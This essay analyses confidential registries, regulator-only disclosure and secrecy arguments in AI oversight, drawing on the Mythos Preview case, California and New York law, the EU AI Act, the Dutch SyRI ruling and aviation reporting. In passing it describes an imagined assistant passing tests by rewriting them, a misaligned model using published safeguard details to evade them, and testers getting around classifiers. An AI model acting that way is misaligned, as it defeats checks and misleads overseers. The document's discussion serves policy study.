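# Confidential registries and restricted disclosure in the oversight of sensitive AI

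## What confidential registries and restricted disclosure are

Restricted disclosure means giving information to named recipients, such as a regulator, who have a duty not to publish it. In AI policy, it concerns systems that a government or company considers too powerful or too sensitive to describe fully in public. It is called regulator-only disclosure when a government body is the only outside recipient. A confidential registry is a standing official list of systems or models whose entries only authorised bodies can read. The European Union's AI Act provides for one that covers AI in policing and border control. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) to report to the state in confidence. The US federal government has a secret framework for testing such models.

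In spring 2026 the American developer Anthropic had to decide whom to tell about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering. Criminals can exploit such flaws if they learn of them before maintainers have fixed them.

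Anthropic used tiered disclosure, giving different groups different amounts of information. On 7 April it told the public that the model existed and roughly what it could do. It reported individual flaws to the people who maintain the software. It let eleven partner organisations, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, use the model itself. It also briefed US officials. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that, according to a company official, these briefings included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the country's main civilian cyber-defence agency. A week later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to the model, although some other agencies were already using it. About two months after the launch, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA's access was imminent.

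Two years earlier, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) had described almost exactly this situation. In its scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to a government coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA independently checks the evidence and alerts the National Security Council, and agencies then work with the developer to find and patch flaws before an adversary has a similar model. In the real case, Anthropic chose the recipients, and CISA got a briefing but not the means to check it. Developers' voluntary promises had allowed this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down one company's framework because it said only that the company "may" engage governments and would "aim to" inform them of a serious unmitigated risk.

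### From full publication to classification

In the most open form of disclosure, a developer publishes everything it knows. Anthropic did this for some flaws that maintainers had already patched, posting technical details and sometimes the method of attack.

Publication with redactions is slightly more closed. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

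A developer can also publish the details later. At launch 99 percent of the flaws still needed fixing, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and for many of these Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had written exactly those words by April. Until then, a reader has to trust that the flaw is real.

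Sharing within a closed group, such as Anthropic's partners, comes next. About 150 more organisations were due to join that group in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Cybersecurity agencies label documents shared this way using the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may pass a document on. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a state bulletin about the model, is labelled CLEAR, the only label that puts no limits on handling.

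Regulator-only disclosure limits access to officials. Large developers in California, for example, must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, meaning their own use of a model. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

Classification is the most restrictive form of disclosure. A government protects classified information by law on national-security grounds and shows it only to people with clearance and a need to know. Nuclear secrets are the standard example, and they already complicate AI testing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that a researcher who prompts a model into inferring such secrets could face criminal penalties for receiving them. Classification also binds more people than an ordinary confidential filing does. A company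 can usually publish the facts in its own confidential report, but it cannot publish classified information that its staff hold.

### Four instruments

None of this settles how the information reaches the recipient in the first place. There are four main ways, and people often confuse them.

A registry is a standing list. New York's frontier AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a simple one. The law received its final signature on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state must publish the list of companies that have filed, without the contact details, according to Public.Law's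 *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The list does not show how many models each company runs. A registry lets an official who knows which companies should be listed see which are missing, which is not possible from only reading reports as they arrive. New York can fine a missing company $1,000 a day.

Periodic reports are due on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened, so they are the natural way to track change. They can also cover work that never leads to a product. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that if developers report only when they release a model, internal uses unrelated to that release may go unrecorded. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the use of internal models changes significantly. One of the figures they most want reported is the share of changes to a company's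 training pipeline that a human expert reviews. A regulator could see from a fall in that share that models were taking over the work of building their successors, before anything went wrong.

An incident report follows a particular event, so what gets reported depends on which events count. California and New York both use the term critical safety incident and define it narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever copies them run the model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The discovery that Mythos Preview could break into operating systems would not have counted, since nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for precise definitions because broad ones bury serious reports under trivial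 ones, and would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. The Forum is an association of the large developers, who would have to do the reporting, so its preference is unsurprising, but its worry about volume is fair. According to an update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May, and verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. A government office that received too many reports could easily develop a similar backlog.

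All three of these depend on what the developer chooses to write. Inspection, or direct access to the model, lets an outsider check what the developer has written. Charnock and colleagues concede that, under their own reporting scheme, a developer could understate its models' risks if no outsider can examine them. As an example of what access can reveal, they cite David Rein of the evaluation group METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

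The EU has gone furthest in writing such access into law. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* of the AI Act allows officials to evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents they have obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. Access can include source code, weights and the computers that host the model, up to everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing. But inspectors see only what they examine, at the time they examine it, and they cannot ask for a model until they learn of it through a registry, a report or a whistleblower.

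### Six kinds of information

Secrecy rules often treat "information about an AI system" as a single thing. It helps to split it into six.

| Kind | Question it answers | Risk of publishing | Risk of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a system? | Rivals learn of a model before its release | Nobody outside knows to ask about it |
| Purpose | What is it for, and who uses it on whom? | Rivals learn a company's working methods | People cannot tell whether it affects them |
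| Capabilities | What can it do? | Attackers learn what is possible; rivals speed up | Defenders have no time to prepare |
| Safeguards | What prevents misuse or loss of control? | Users, or the model itself, learn how to evade them | Outside experts cannot point out weaknesses |
| Security | What protects the weights from theft? | Thieves learn where to look | Nobody can judge whether the protection is adequate |
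| Failures | What has gone wrong? | Attackers exploit faults that remain open | Other developers repeat the mistake |

The two right-hand columns do not rise and fall together, so a single rule works badly. A rule strict enough to protect the details of a company's defences will also hide the fact that a system exists, which is seldom dangerous to know and which an affected person needs before they can ask anything else. If officials loosen the rule until existence and purpose become public, they also reveal details that would help thieves. The need for secrecy can also change over time. Anthropic had good reason to hide an unpatched flaw in April, but that reason no longer applies once the flaw is patched.

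Even a single row of the table can need more than one rule. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. A company can generally describe its training methods without exposing a weakness, but disclosing the exact design of a monitor may help an attacker get past it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction within security. They would give only governments the locations of data centres and the list of known vulnerabilities in a developer's software, but would also let other developers and independent experts see how the company handles encryption and access controls. They call this differential disclosure. They would show competitors the evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities, which helps everyone prepare, but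 withhold the list of its training data, which is mostly a trade secret. Information can be "sensitive" because releasing it would endanger the public or because it would harm the company's business, and a blanket rule lets a company cite public danger to protect its commercial interests.

Some information is hard to sort. Kolt and colleagues admit that an advanced alignment technique is both a capability and a safeguard, and they offer no precise boundary. A model's existence can also be sensitive if disclosing it reveals a large training run months before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay. They acknowledge that, for now, developers will largely decide the doubtful cases.

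### The actors, and how public-records laws work

The developer builds the model and knows most about it. The deployer uses it, and may be a bank, a police force or the developer itself. The regulator receives the information the law requires, and Kolt and colleagues list four things it needs to be a fit recipient: secure systems, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. A legislature sets these terms and can ask how the regulator has applied them. Courts settle disputes over penalties and access to documents. Outside researchers find faults that developers and officials have missed, if they are given enough information. The people whom a system affects usually know least, and they have little recourse under the new state laws. In both California and New York, the attorney general can sue over a missing or misleading report, but private citizens cannot.

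Citizens and researchers do have one general tool, public-records law, which lets anyone request government documents. The US federal version is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A person writes to an agency and describes the records they want, usually without having to give a reason. The agency searches its files and must release what it finds unless one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies. These include classified information, confidential commercial information and anything another statute protects from disclosure. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency should black out that part and release the rest. A requester who thinks the agency has withheld too much can appeal and then sue, and the agency must justify its refusal in court.

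Public records laws cover the government's files, not a company's, so a developer's risk assessment becomes open to requests only when the developer sends it to a regulator. This gives developers a reason to resist reporting, and legislatures have responded by exempting whole classes of documents. The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports, internal-use risk assessments and certain whistleblower reports from the state's Public Records Act. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such a limit, and they found that these documents "may contain" information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Some surely will, but the exemption covers each report in full, including the harmless parts. A Californian who wants to know only the date of an incident has no right to see the report that contains it.

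## Reasons for keeping information about AI from the public

California's lawmakers exempted safety reports from its public-records law partly because publishing them might help someone do harm. Companies and governments also give three other reasons for secrecy. People who know how a system evaluates them can game it. Rival developers can copy what they read, or speed up their own work in response. And developers who expect publicity may tell officials less, or avoid looking for problems. Each reason justifies withholding some information about AI, but much less than a blanket exemption covers.

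### Publication helps attackers

Secrecy protects the public from attackers only if the attackers do not already know the information, could use it before anyone stopped them, and will not learn it before defenders have had time to act. Software engineers have long experience with these three conditions through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which keeps flaws secret for a limited time.

A person who finds a software flaw tells the maintainers privately, and they agree on an embargo, a period during which neither side will publish. The maintainers release a patch, and the finder then publishes the details so that users know why they should update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. If the embargo ends before the patch is ready, the finder can publish anyway. Without that threat, a company could leave a flaw open for years, because customers who do not know about it cannot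 complain.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the company aims to publish the details of a critical or high-severity flaw after 30 days and of any other flaw after 45, or as soon as a patch is out. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days. The most dangerous flaws therefore stay secret for the shortest time. There is a case for this, since an attacker may well find a serious flaw independently, and users who know about it can at least switch the software off until there is a patch.

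AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same software flaw a researcher has found. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) wrote as a coordinator for several large software projects that already limited embargoes to 90 days. The number of new reports had overwhelmed their private process. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop keeping such reports secret. Coopersmith (2026) replied in the same discussion that other maintainers facing a similar number of reports seemed to agree, and gave the Linux kernel as an example.

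The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an embargo that failed. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found a Linux vulnerability known as Dirty Frag and arranged five days of silence so that Linux distributions could prepare patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed within a day that attackers were using the flaw. Embargoes can still be useful, and five more days of silence would have helped many Linux users, but keeping Kim's report more secret would not have stopped the others from publishing. As the article's title suggests, even a successful embargo now gives users less time, because an attacker can use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw before most users have installed the patch.

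Maintainers may also be unable to fix flaws in the time they get. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported 6,202 high-severity or critical flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Volunteers run many such projects. A 30-day deadline is reasonable for a team with one serious flaw to fix, but a team with 40 will probably miss it, and publishing the unfixed flaws then exposes the users the deadline was supposed to protect.

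Coordinated disclosure works because somebody can fix the flaw, as is the case for some findings about AI. If a researcher finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, the developer can usually block it on its own servers, and every user gets the fix at once. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, points out that a jailbreak for one model often works on others, so the finder may need to warn several competing companies. And if a company has released a model's weights for download, it cannot fix the copies people already have.

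A dangerous capability is different because there is nothing to patch. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a second scenario, in which someone improves a freely available biological design tool until it gives real help in designing pathogens. Governments respond by tracking progress in the field and gradually developing countermeasures. This could take years, and secrecy gives them time to do it. But the paper also warns that weaker models may eventually gain abilities that only the most advanced ones have today, at which point hiding the original finding protects nobody. No one can know in advance when that will happen, so officials cannot set a deadline as they would for a software flaw, but they can set a date to review whether the secret is still worth keeping.

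Bommasani and colleagues think developers can safely publish general descriptions of a model's risks, especially if other models have already shown the same risks, but should withhold details of specific weaknesses until those who can fix them have been warned. Several models can now find software flaws, for example, so an attacker learns little from reading that another one can. Secrecy about a company's security measures, which may stay in place for years, is harder to judge.

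### Publication lets people game the system

A government that explains how it looks for fraud may teach people how to avoid getting caught. The Dutch state made this argument about Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which it used to find people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes.

SyRI linked records from the tax authority, municipalities, benefits agencies and other public bodies. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, property and past penalties. A risk model gave each case points for signs of possible fraud, with more points for rarer signs. If the total reached a cut-off, analysts at a government inspectorate checked the case and could recommend an investigation. The resulting "risk report" could stay on file for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask to see it. Nobody had to tell the person concerned. The state announced the start of each project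 in its Government Gazette, and people could ask whether the register held a report about them.

The state kept the model and its indicators secret because citizens could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. This is plausible for some indicators. One example from the parliamentary record was a person who had several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles within a short time. Someone running an undeclared car business could avoid detection by registering the next car in a cousin's name. Other indicators were contradictions between a person's own claims, such as receiving social assistance as a single person and a healthcare allowance as a married one. If a person hears about this check and withdraws the false claim, the state has achieved its aim at less expense than an investigation. The argument for secrecy is therefore strong for indicators that are only rough signs of fraud,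 but it weakens as they get closer to the fraud itself.

Several civil-rights groups sued, and in February 2020 they won. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use risk profiles to fight it. They did not reject the claim that people would adjust their behaviour, but they objected that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

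The state told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and did not learn from data. The judges could not tell whether this was correct, because the state had not shown them the model or given them any other verifiable information. They also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. The state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk of bias, in that the model might treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The state pointed out that human analysts removed false positives, but the judges could not rely on this safeguard because the way the analysts made their final selection was also secret.

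Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a government may interfere with it only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The Hague District Court held that the SyRI law failed this test because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and because no independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed so much data. The court ruled that the provisions behind SyRI had no binding effect.

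The judges did not order the state to hand over the model. They wrote that the law failed without insight into the model, "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate" for the lack of it. This leaves room for a secret model that an independent body examines properly. SyRI had no such review. The committee that advised on projects consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud, and the data-protection authority had only general oversight afterwards. The risk of claimants gaming the system could not have justified keeping the model from the judges, since they would not use it to get benefits.

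Tests of AI models raise the same problem. If a developer knows the exact questions in a capability evaluation, it can train a model to do well or badly on them. An evaluator can prevent this by hiding the questions while publishing what the test measures and how the model scored. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use published details of its safeguards to get around them, a possibility the Dutch state did not have to consider. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, so a future model may have been trained on any details that are published.

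### Publication gives away trade secrets or speeds up a race

A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not have it. If the law makes a developer publish a training method it spent heavily to create, rivals can use the method without paying to develop it, and the developer has less reason to invest in new ones. Drug companies have made much the same argument in court about their trial data.

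The argument for commercial secrecy fails for anything that competitors already know, and Bommasani and colleagues think developers could publish such information with little or no disadvantage to themselves. They also cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 31 percent for information about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for information about how people used their models and with what effect. Some of the missing information must be commercially useful. But Anthropic had published a breakdown of the tasks for which people used its models, and companies that release their models' weights were more open on average than those that do not, especially about how they built their models. When a company says it cannot publish something, a regulator can check whether a competitor already does.

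Charnock and colleagues identify information that a company has stronger reasons to keep private. For example, the share of computing power that a company devotes to its internal models could show a rival where the company is concentrating its research. A detailed account of how staff use the models could reveal working methods that the rival has not thought of. The company can often still publish a summary. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive on average, which reveals a lot about the pace of progress but would give a rival very little help in copying it.

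None of this is a good reason to keep the information from a regulator, which does not sell models. Bommasani and colleagues see little risk in giving governments sensitive commercial information, provided governments can keep it secure. That condition matters because an agency that collects every developer's secrets becomes an attractive target for thieves.

One reason for secrecy is that disclosure could intensify a race between AI companies. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power into automating AI research, others may feel they have to do the same, and may cut corners on safety to keep up. Because of this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give such figures only to regulators, or to outside experts under non-disclosure agreements. But the argument depends on rivals learning about the shift mainly from official disclosures. AI companies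 recruit from one another and advertise their own progress, so rivals often have a fair idea already. Secrecy can also make a race worse, because a company that does not know how far ahead its competitor is may assume the lead is large.

Publishing safety practices could have the opposite effect. Bommasani and colleagues expect public comparison to produce a "race to the top", in which no company wants to look careless. Charnock and colleagues are less sure, because a developer might point to a competitor with weaker rules and argue that its own are good enough. Neither group has measured the effect, so for now the race argument is a reasonable concern about publishing a few figures on computing power and automation, but a poor reason for a company to hide its safety practices.

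### Publication makes developers less candid

This argument has better evidence than the race argument, and most of it comes from aviation. In 1997 freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports it had received. According to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007), airlines and other operators protested, accident investigators stopped sending the authority additional information, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level. In 2001 parliament voted unanimously for a new system. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes this system, which required people in aviation to report, kept their reports confidential and did not punish them for reporting.

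Dekker and Laursen found the same pattern more widely. Reports increased greatly when a system became confidential, and dropped sharply or stopped when court proceedings, for example, might expose the reporters. They attributed this to fear of retribution from managers, employers or other agencies. So people fear publicity mostly because it can lead to punishment, and a system that protects reporters from punishment might be able to publish their reports.

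The United States has run such a system since 1976, set up after an accident that secrecy had made more likely. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's account in *ASRS*, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing in the same place six weeks earlier. The crew reported it through United's new internal programme, and United warned its own pilots, but there was no way for the warning to reach TWA's pilots.

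The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the aviation community did not trust an agency that could also punish it. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to discipline anyone, to receive the reports. This arrangement became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

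Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics or anyone else can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first looks for reports of crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect, and passes them to the authorities with the names still on them. Two analysts read each of the other reports within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to ask what happened. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends a warning without names to whoever can deal with it. Staff then return the strip to the reporter as a receipt, keep no copy, and delete any names of people or companies from the text. Reports that analysts choose for full analysis go into a database that anyone can search online, and NASA destroys the originals.

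The reporter also gets limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to take action against anybody, except over crimes and accidents. If it discovers a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the act was not deliberate and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the person had no other violation in the previous five years and sent their report to NASA within ten days. Reynard thought the system could perhaps have worked without this waiver, but not without the ban on using the reports.

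By the end of 2023, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA said in 2021 that confidentiality had never failed under NASA's management. NASA hides who made each report but publishes much of its content, so the public has been able to read what pilots did wrong. By contrast, California's exemption for AI gives nobody outside government a right to read the reports, although so few companies build frontier models that anyone can guess who is reporting.

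That small number also makes the aviation model harder to copy. Once NASA removes an airline's name, a report could describe an incident at any of dozens of airlines, but a report about an AI model with an unusual new ability may point to one company even without a name. Confidentiality may also not be enough to make a company honest, because a company has investors and a reputation to protect, and a pilot who admits a mistake is more like one of its engineers than the company itself. *ASRS* notes that organisations with closed reporting systems may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad, and that even a good voluntary system does not produce a representative sample of what goes wrong.

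Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may look less hard for problems if they must publish what they find. Confidential outside reviews could help. But a regulator that reads a damaging report can still act on it, so keeping the report from the public does not remove the company's main reason to be careful about what it writes. The FAA faced this problem in 1975 and solved it by having another organization receive the reports.

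Developers may also report badly because they have too much to report. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "reporting fatigue" when people have to deal with many separate processes. A developer may have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and under the EU's code of practice within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days for makers of digital products. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adds that if definitions are vague, companies that fear liability will report everything. Secrecy does not help, since a confidential form takes as long to fill in as a public one. Bommasani and colleagues would combine the processes and start with a narrow list of reportable events. They would also let agencies pass anonymised findings to other developers, so that a company that reports may learn something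 in return.

### What each argument justifies

| Argument | What to withhold | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, if someone can fix the problem | Working details of the flaw | Everyone except those who can fix it or check the fix | Until a patch is out, or a deadline of weeks passes |
| Attackers, if no one can | Details that would help someone reproduce a dangerous capability | Everyone except officials and the experts who build defences | Until defences exist or the knowledge is common, with regular reviews |
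| Gaming | Exact indicators, weights and test questions | The people or companies under assessment, but not courts or independent reviewers | While they are in use |
| Trade secrets and races | Methods and figures that rivals do not have | Competitors, and therefore the public, but not regulators | Until release, or until rivals catch up |
| Candour | The identity of the person who reports | The public and any official who could punish them | Permanently |

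None of these arguments justifies hiding that a system exists or what it is for, except for a short delay when a model is unreleased. Even the Dutch state announced its SyRI projects. The arguments also don't justify an exemption as broad as California's, which covers a whole report when only an engineer's name or an unpatched flaw may need protection.

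## When disclosure to a regulator alone would be enough

Sixteen AI companies accepted a version of regulator-only disclosure in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would share the rest with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, describes how this could work before a company trains a new model. For example, a company could tell the public that its data centre is secure enough to meet its commitments, and tell only the government what the security measures are. The public would then rely on officials to check this claim.

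The argument that this is good enough goes as follows:

1. The purpose of disclosure is to get faults in AI systems fixed before they do harm, and to put right any harm they have done.
2. The regulator receives all the facts it needs to find a fault.
3. Its staff can recognise the fault from those facts.
4. It can force the developer to fix the fault.
5. It will do so, because it follows rules that the public knows and somebody independent checks that it follows them.
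6. Anyone whom the system has already harmed can get compensation or a new decision.
7. Publishing the same facts would therefore achieve nothing more, and might help attackers or rivals.

Disclosure to a regulator alone would be enough if six conditions were met. The regulator needs true and complete information, competence, and the power to act. It must work under public rules, with an independent check on its actions. People whom a system harms must have a remedy.

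### How each condition can fail

In each of these imagined cases, one condition fails and the other five hold.

A developer tells the regulator about a new chatbot, including tests in which it refused to help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer's own biologists use a second version that does not refuse, but the developer considers it a laboratory tool and leaves it out of the file. Officials carefully examine the file, which is accurate but incomplete, and approve the chatbot. Someone later steals the second version.

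*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a legal problem that makes this more likely. Regulators cannot independently find out which systems a company uses internally. If a law covers only systems above a certain size or level of ability, officials may need facts about a system to show that the law applies before they can legally demand those facts. Belfield suggests a partial check. The length of a training run, its computing power, the amount of data and the model's expected ability should be roughly in proportion, so officials can question a company whose figures do not fit together. This could expose a false report, but not a model that the company never reported. Drug companies' reports to medicines regulators are a real test of this condition (see "What restricted drug-safety data shows").

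A regulator may lack the expertise to interpret what a developer discloses, even when the developer withholds nothing. Suppose a developer sends the regulator 40,000 pages of logs from a programming assistant. An experienced reader would notice that the assistant passes many of its tests by rewriting them, but the regulator's engineers have never seen a model do this. They read the summary, see a pass rate of 98 percent and approve the assistant. Governments can be more capable than this. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests. The testers found several ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that governments could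 also build expertise by receiving the detailed results of outside reviews.

A competent regulator may still lack the legal authority to act on what it learns. It might learn from a report that a model many electricity companies use to balance supply will cut off whole towns in a rare kind of cold weather. In this example, the law lets the regulator demand reports and award compensation, but not order changes, and the developer thinks the fix can wait for the next version. The electricity companies would switch the model off themselves if they knew, but the regulator must keep the report confidential.

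Secret rules can do harm even if officials apply them honestly. For example, a regulator that tests AI models for answering emergency calls might privately decide to allow models to misunderstand callers with foreign accents up to twice as often as other callers. A judge with access to the files could confirm that the regulator's staff apply this rule consistently, but many callers would object to the rule if they knew it existed.

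Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, makes a similar point about police searches. People accept that a court may keep a particular search warrant secret, but would not accept a secret law on when the police may search a house. But the US government kept secret the basic rules for adding people to its No-Fly List and removing them. Manes would judge a secret rule by how much it affects the public, how unexpected it is, how much detail the government has released, how long the secrecy will last and how deep it goes. The first two factors count against keeping the rule about accents secret, because it affects the public and they would not expect it. The regulator could perhaps keep its exact pass mark secret to stop developers from gaming the test, but callers should know that the mark depends on their accent. The federal government's tests of frontier models raise similar questions (see "Secret evidence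 and secret rules in United States model testing").

An independent check matters most when the regulator has something to hide. Suppose the regulator approved a tutoring model last year and now receives an accurate report that the model encourages some depressed teenagers to hide their illness from their parents. Under its published rules it should suspend the model, but its director does not want to admit a mistake just before a budget vote and puts the report aside until next year. No auditor, court or legislative committee can open the file. Governments have dealt with this problem for much longer in military and intelligence work (see "How classified programmes are overseen").

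Finally, a regulator may fix a fault without helping the people already harmed by it. Suppose a regulator finds that a bank's model wrongly rejects mortgage applicants who have moved house often, and orders the bank to correct it within a month. An auditor confirms that the regulator acted properly. But nobody tells the 3,000 people the model has already rejected, so they do not know they have grounds to appeal. The regulator could solve this without publishing the file, by making the bank write to each of them.

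Three of these conditions cannot hold if only the regulator and the developer know anything. The public has to be able to read the rules, an independent check requires someone besides the regulator to see the disclosed information, and people cannot claim a remedy for a decision they don't know about. Disclosure to a regulator alone can therefore be enough for a system's details, but not for its existence or the rules that apply to it.

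### What publication adds

Publication can partly make up for a regulator that fails one of these conditions. One reason is that more people can look for errors. Bommasani and colleagues note that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify the harm a technology does, and that thousands of people are willing to test AI models. These people have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and no contract with the company. Because one company had published its safety framework, analysts could read it and mark it down for promising only what the company "may" do.

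People affected by a system also know things that its developer does not. A woman who learns that a model rejected her mortgage application because of her old addresses can explain that the army kept moving her. Even a regulator's complete file on the model would not contain that fact. Publication helps her only if it lets her connect the model with her own case, and a description of the model's purpose and main inputs would often do that better than its source code.

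When a disclosure is public, buyers can choose another product and voters can ask for a different law. Belfield points out that schools and job centres could plan for a powerful model if companies announced when they expected to finish training it. Public disclosure also makes it harder for a company to tell the public one thing and officials another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of ExxonMobil, whose researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company's public statements presented such predictions as uncertain. If an AI company's public statements contradicted its confidential report, only the regulator could notice.

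But publication does not replace every condition. Customers cannot abandon a model that their employer or government makes them use, and a published report does not compensate anybody. Critics call disclosure that leads to no real change "transparency washing". The most distinctive benefit of publication may be that it lets the public watch the regulator, which the regulator cannot do for itself.

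### Regulatory capture

A regulator needs watching partly because the industry it regulates may come to control it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and benefit most from it. An industry gains a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses a little and has little reason to find out. One of his examples is truck weight limits in the 1930s, when trucks competed with railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck serving two or more railway stations to carry only half as much as a truck serving one. Stigler also noted that the US airline regulator had not let any new major airline start up since 1938.

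Regulatory capture is likely in AI. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the danger is greater where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies have most of the resources. Capture can happen without bribery because, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes, regulators find it hard not to defer to the expertise of the companies they regulate.

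Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, explain why secrecy makes capturing a regulator more valuable to a company. In their model, Congress relies on an agency to find out whether a company's costs are low, so that it does not overpay. The agency sometimes obtains proof, which it cannot forge but can hide by telling Congress that it found nothing. The company gains from this silence, so it has a reason to reward the agency, perhaps by giving officials jobs later or by not criticising the agency in public. If Congress could get the proof elsewhere, the agency's silence would be worth much less to the company. An AI regulator that alone receives a developer's safety tests is in the same position as this agency, because it could hide a dangerous result by saying that its review found no problems.

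In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese think some of Stigler's language exaggerates the power of business. Companies often oppose costly rules and lose. Within about a decade of his article, the US government had removed many of the rules that protected airlines and trucking companies from competition, which his theory did not predict. His evidence was also thin. He found stricter weight limits on trucks in states where railways carried goods over shorter distances, and took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But those states may have had denser populations, where heavy trucks could have hit more people.

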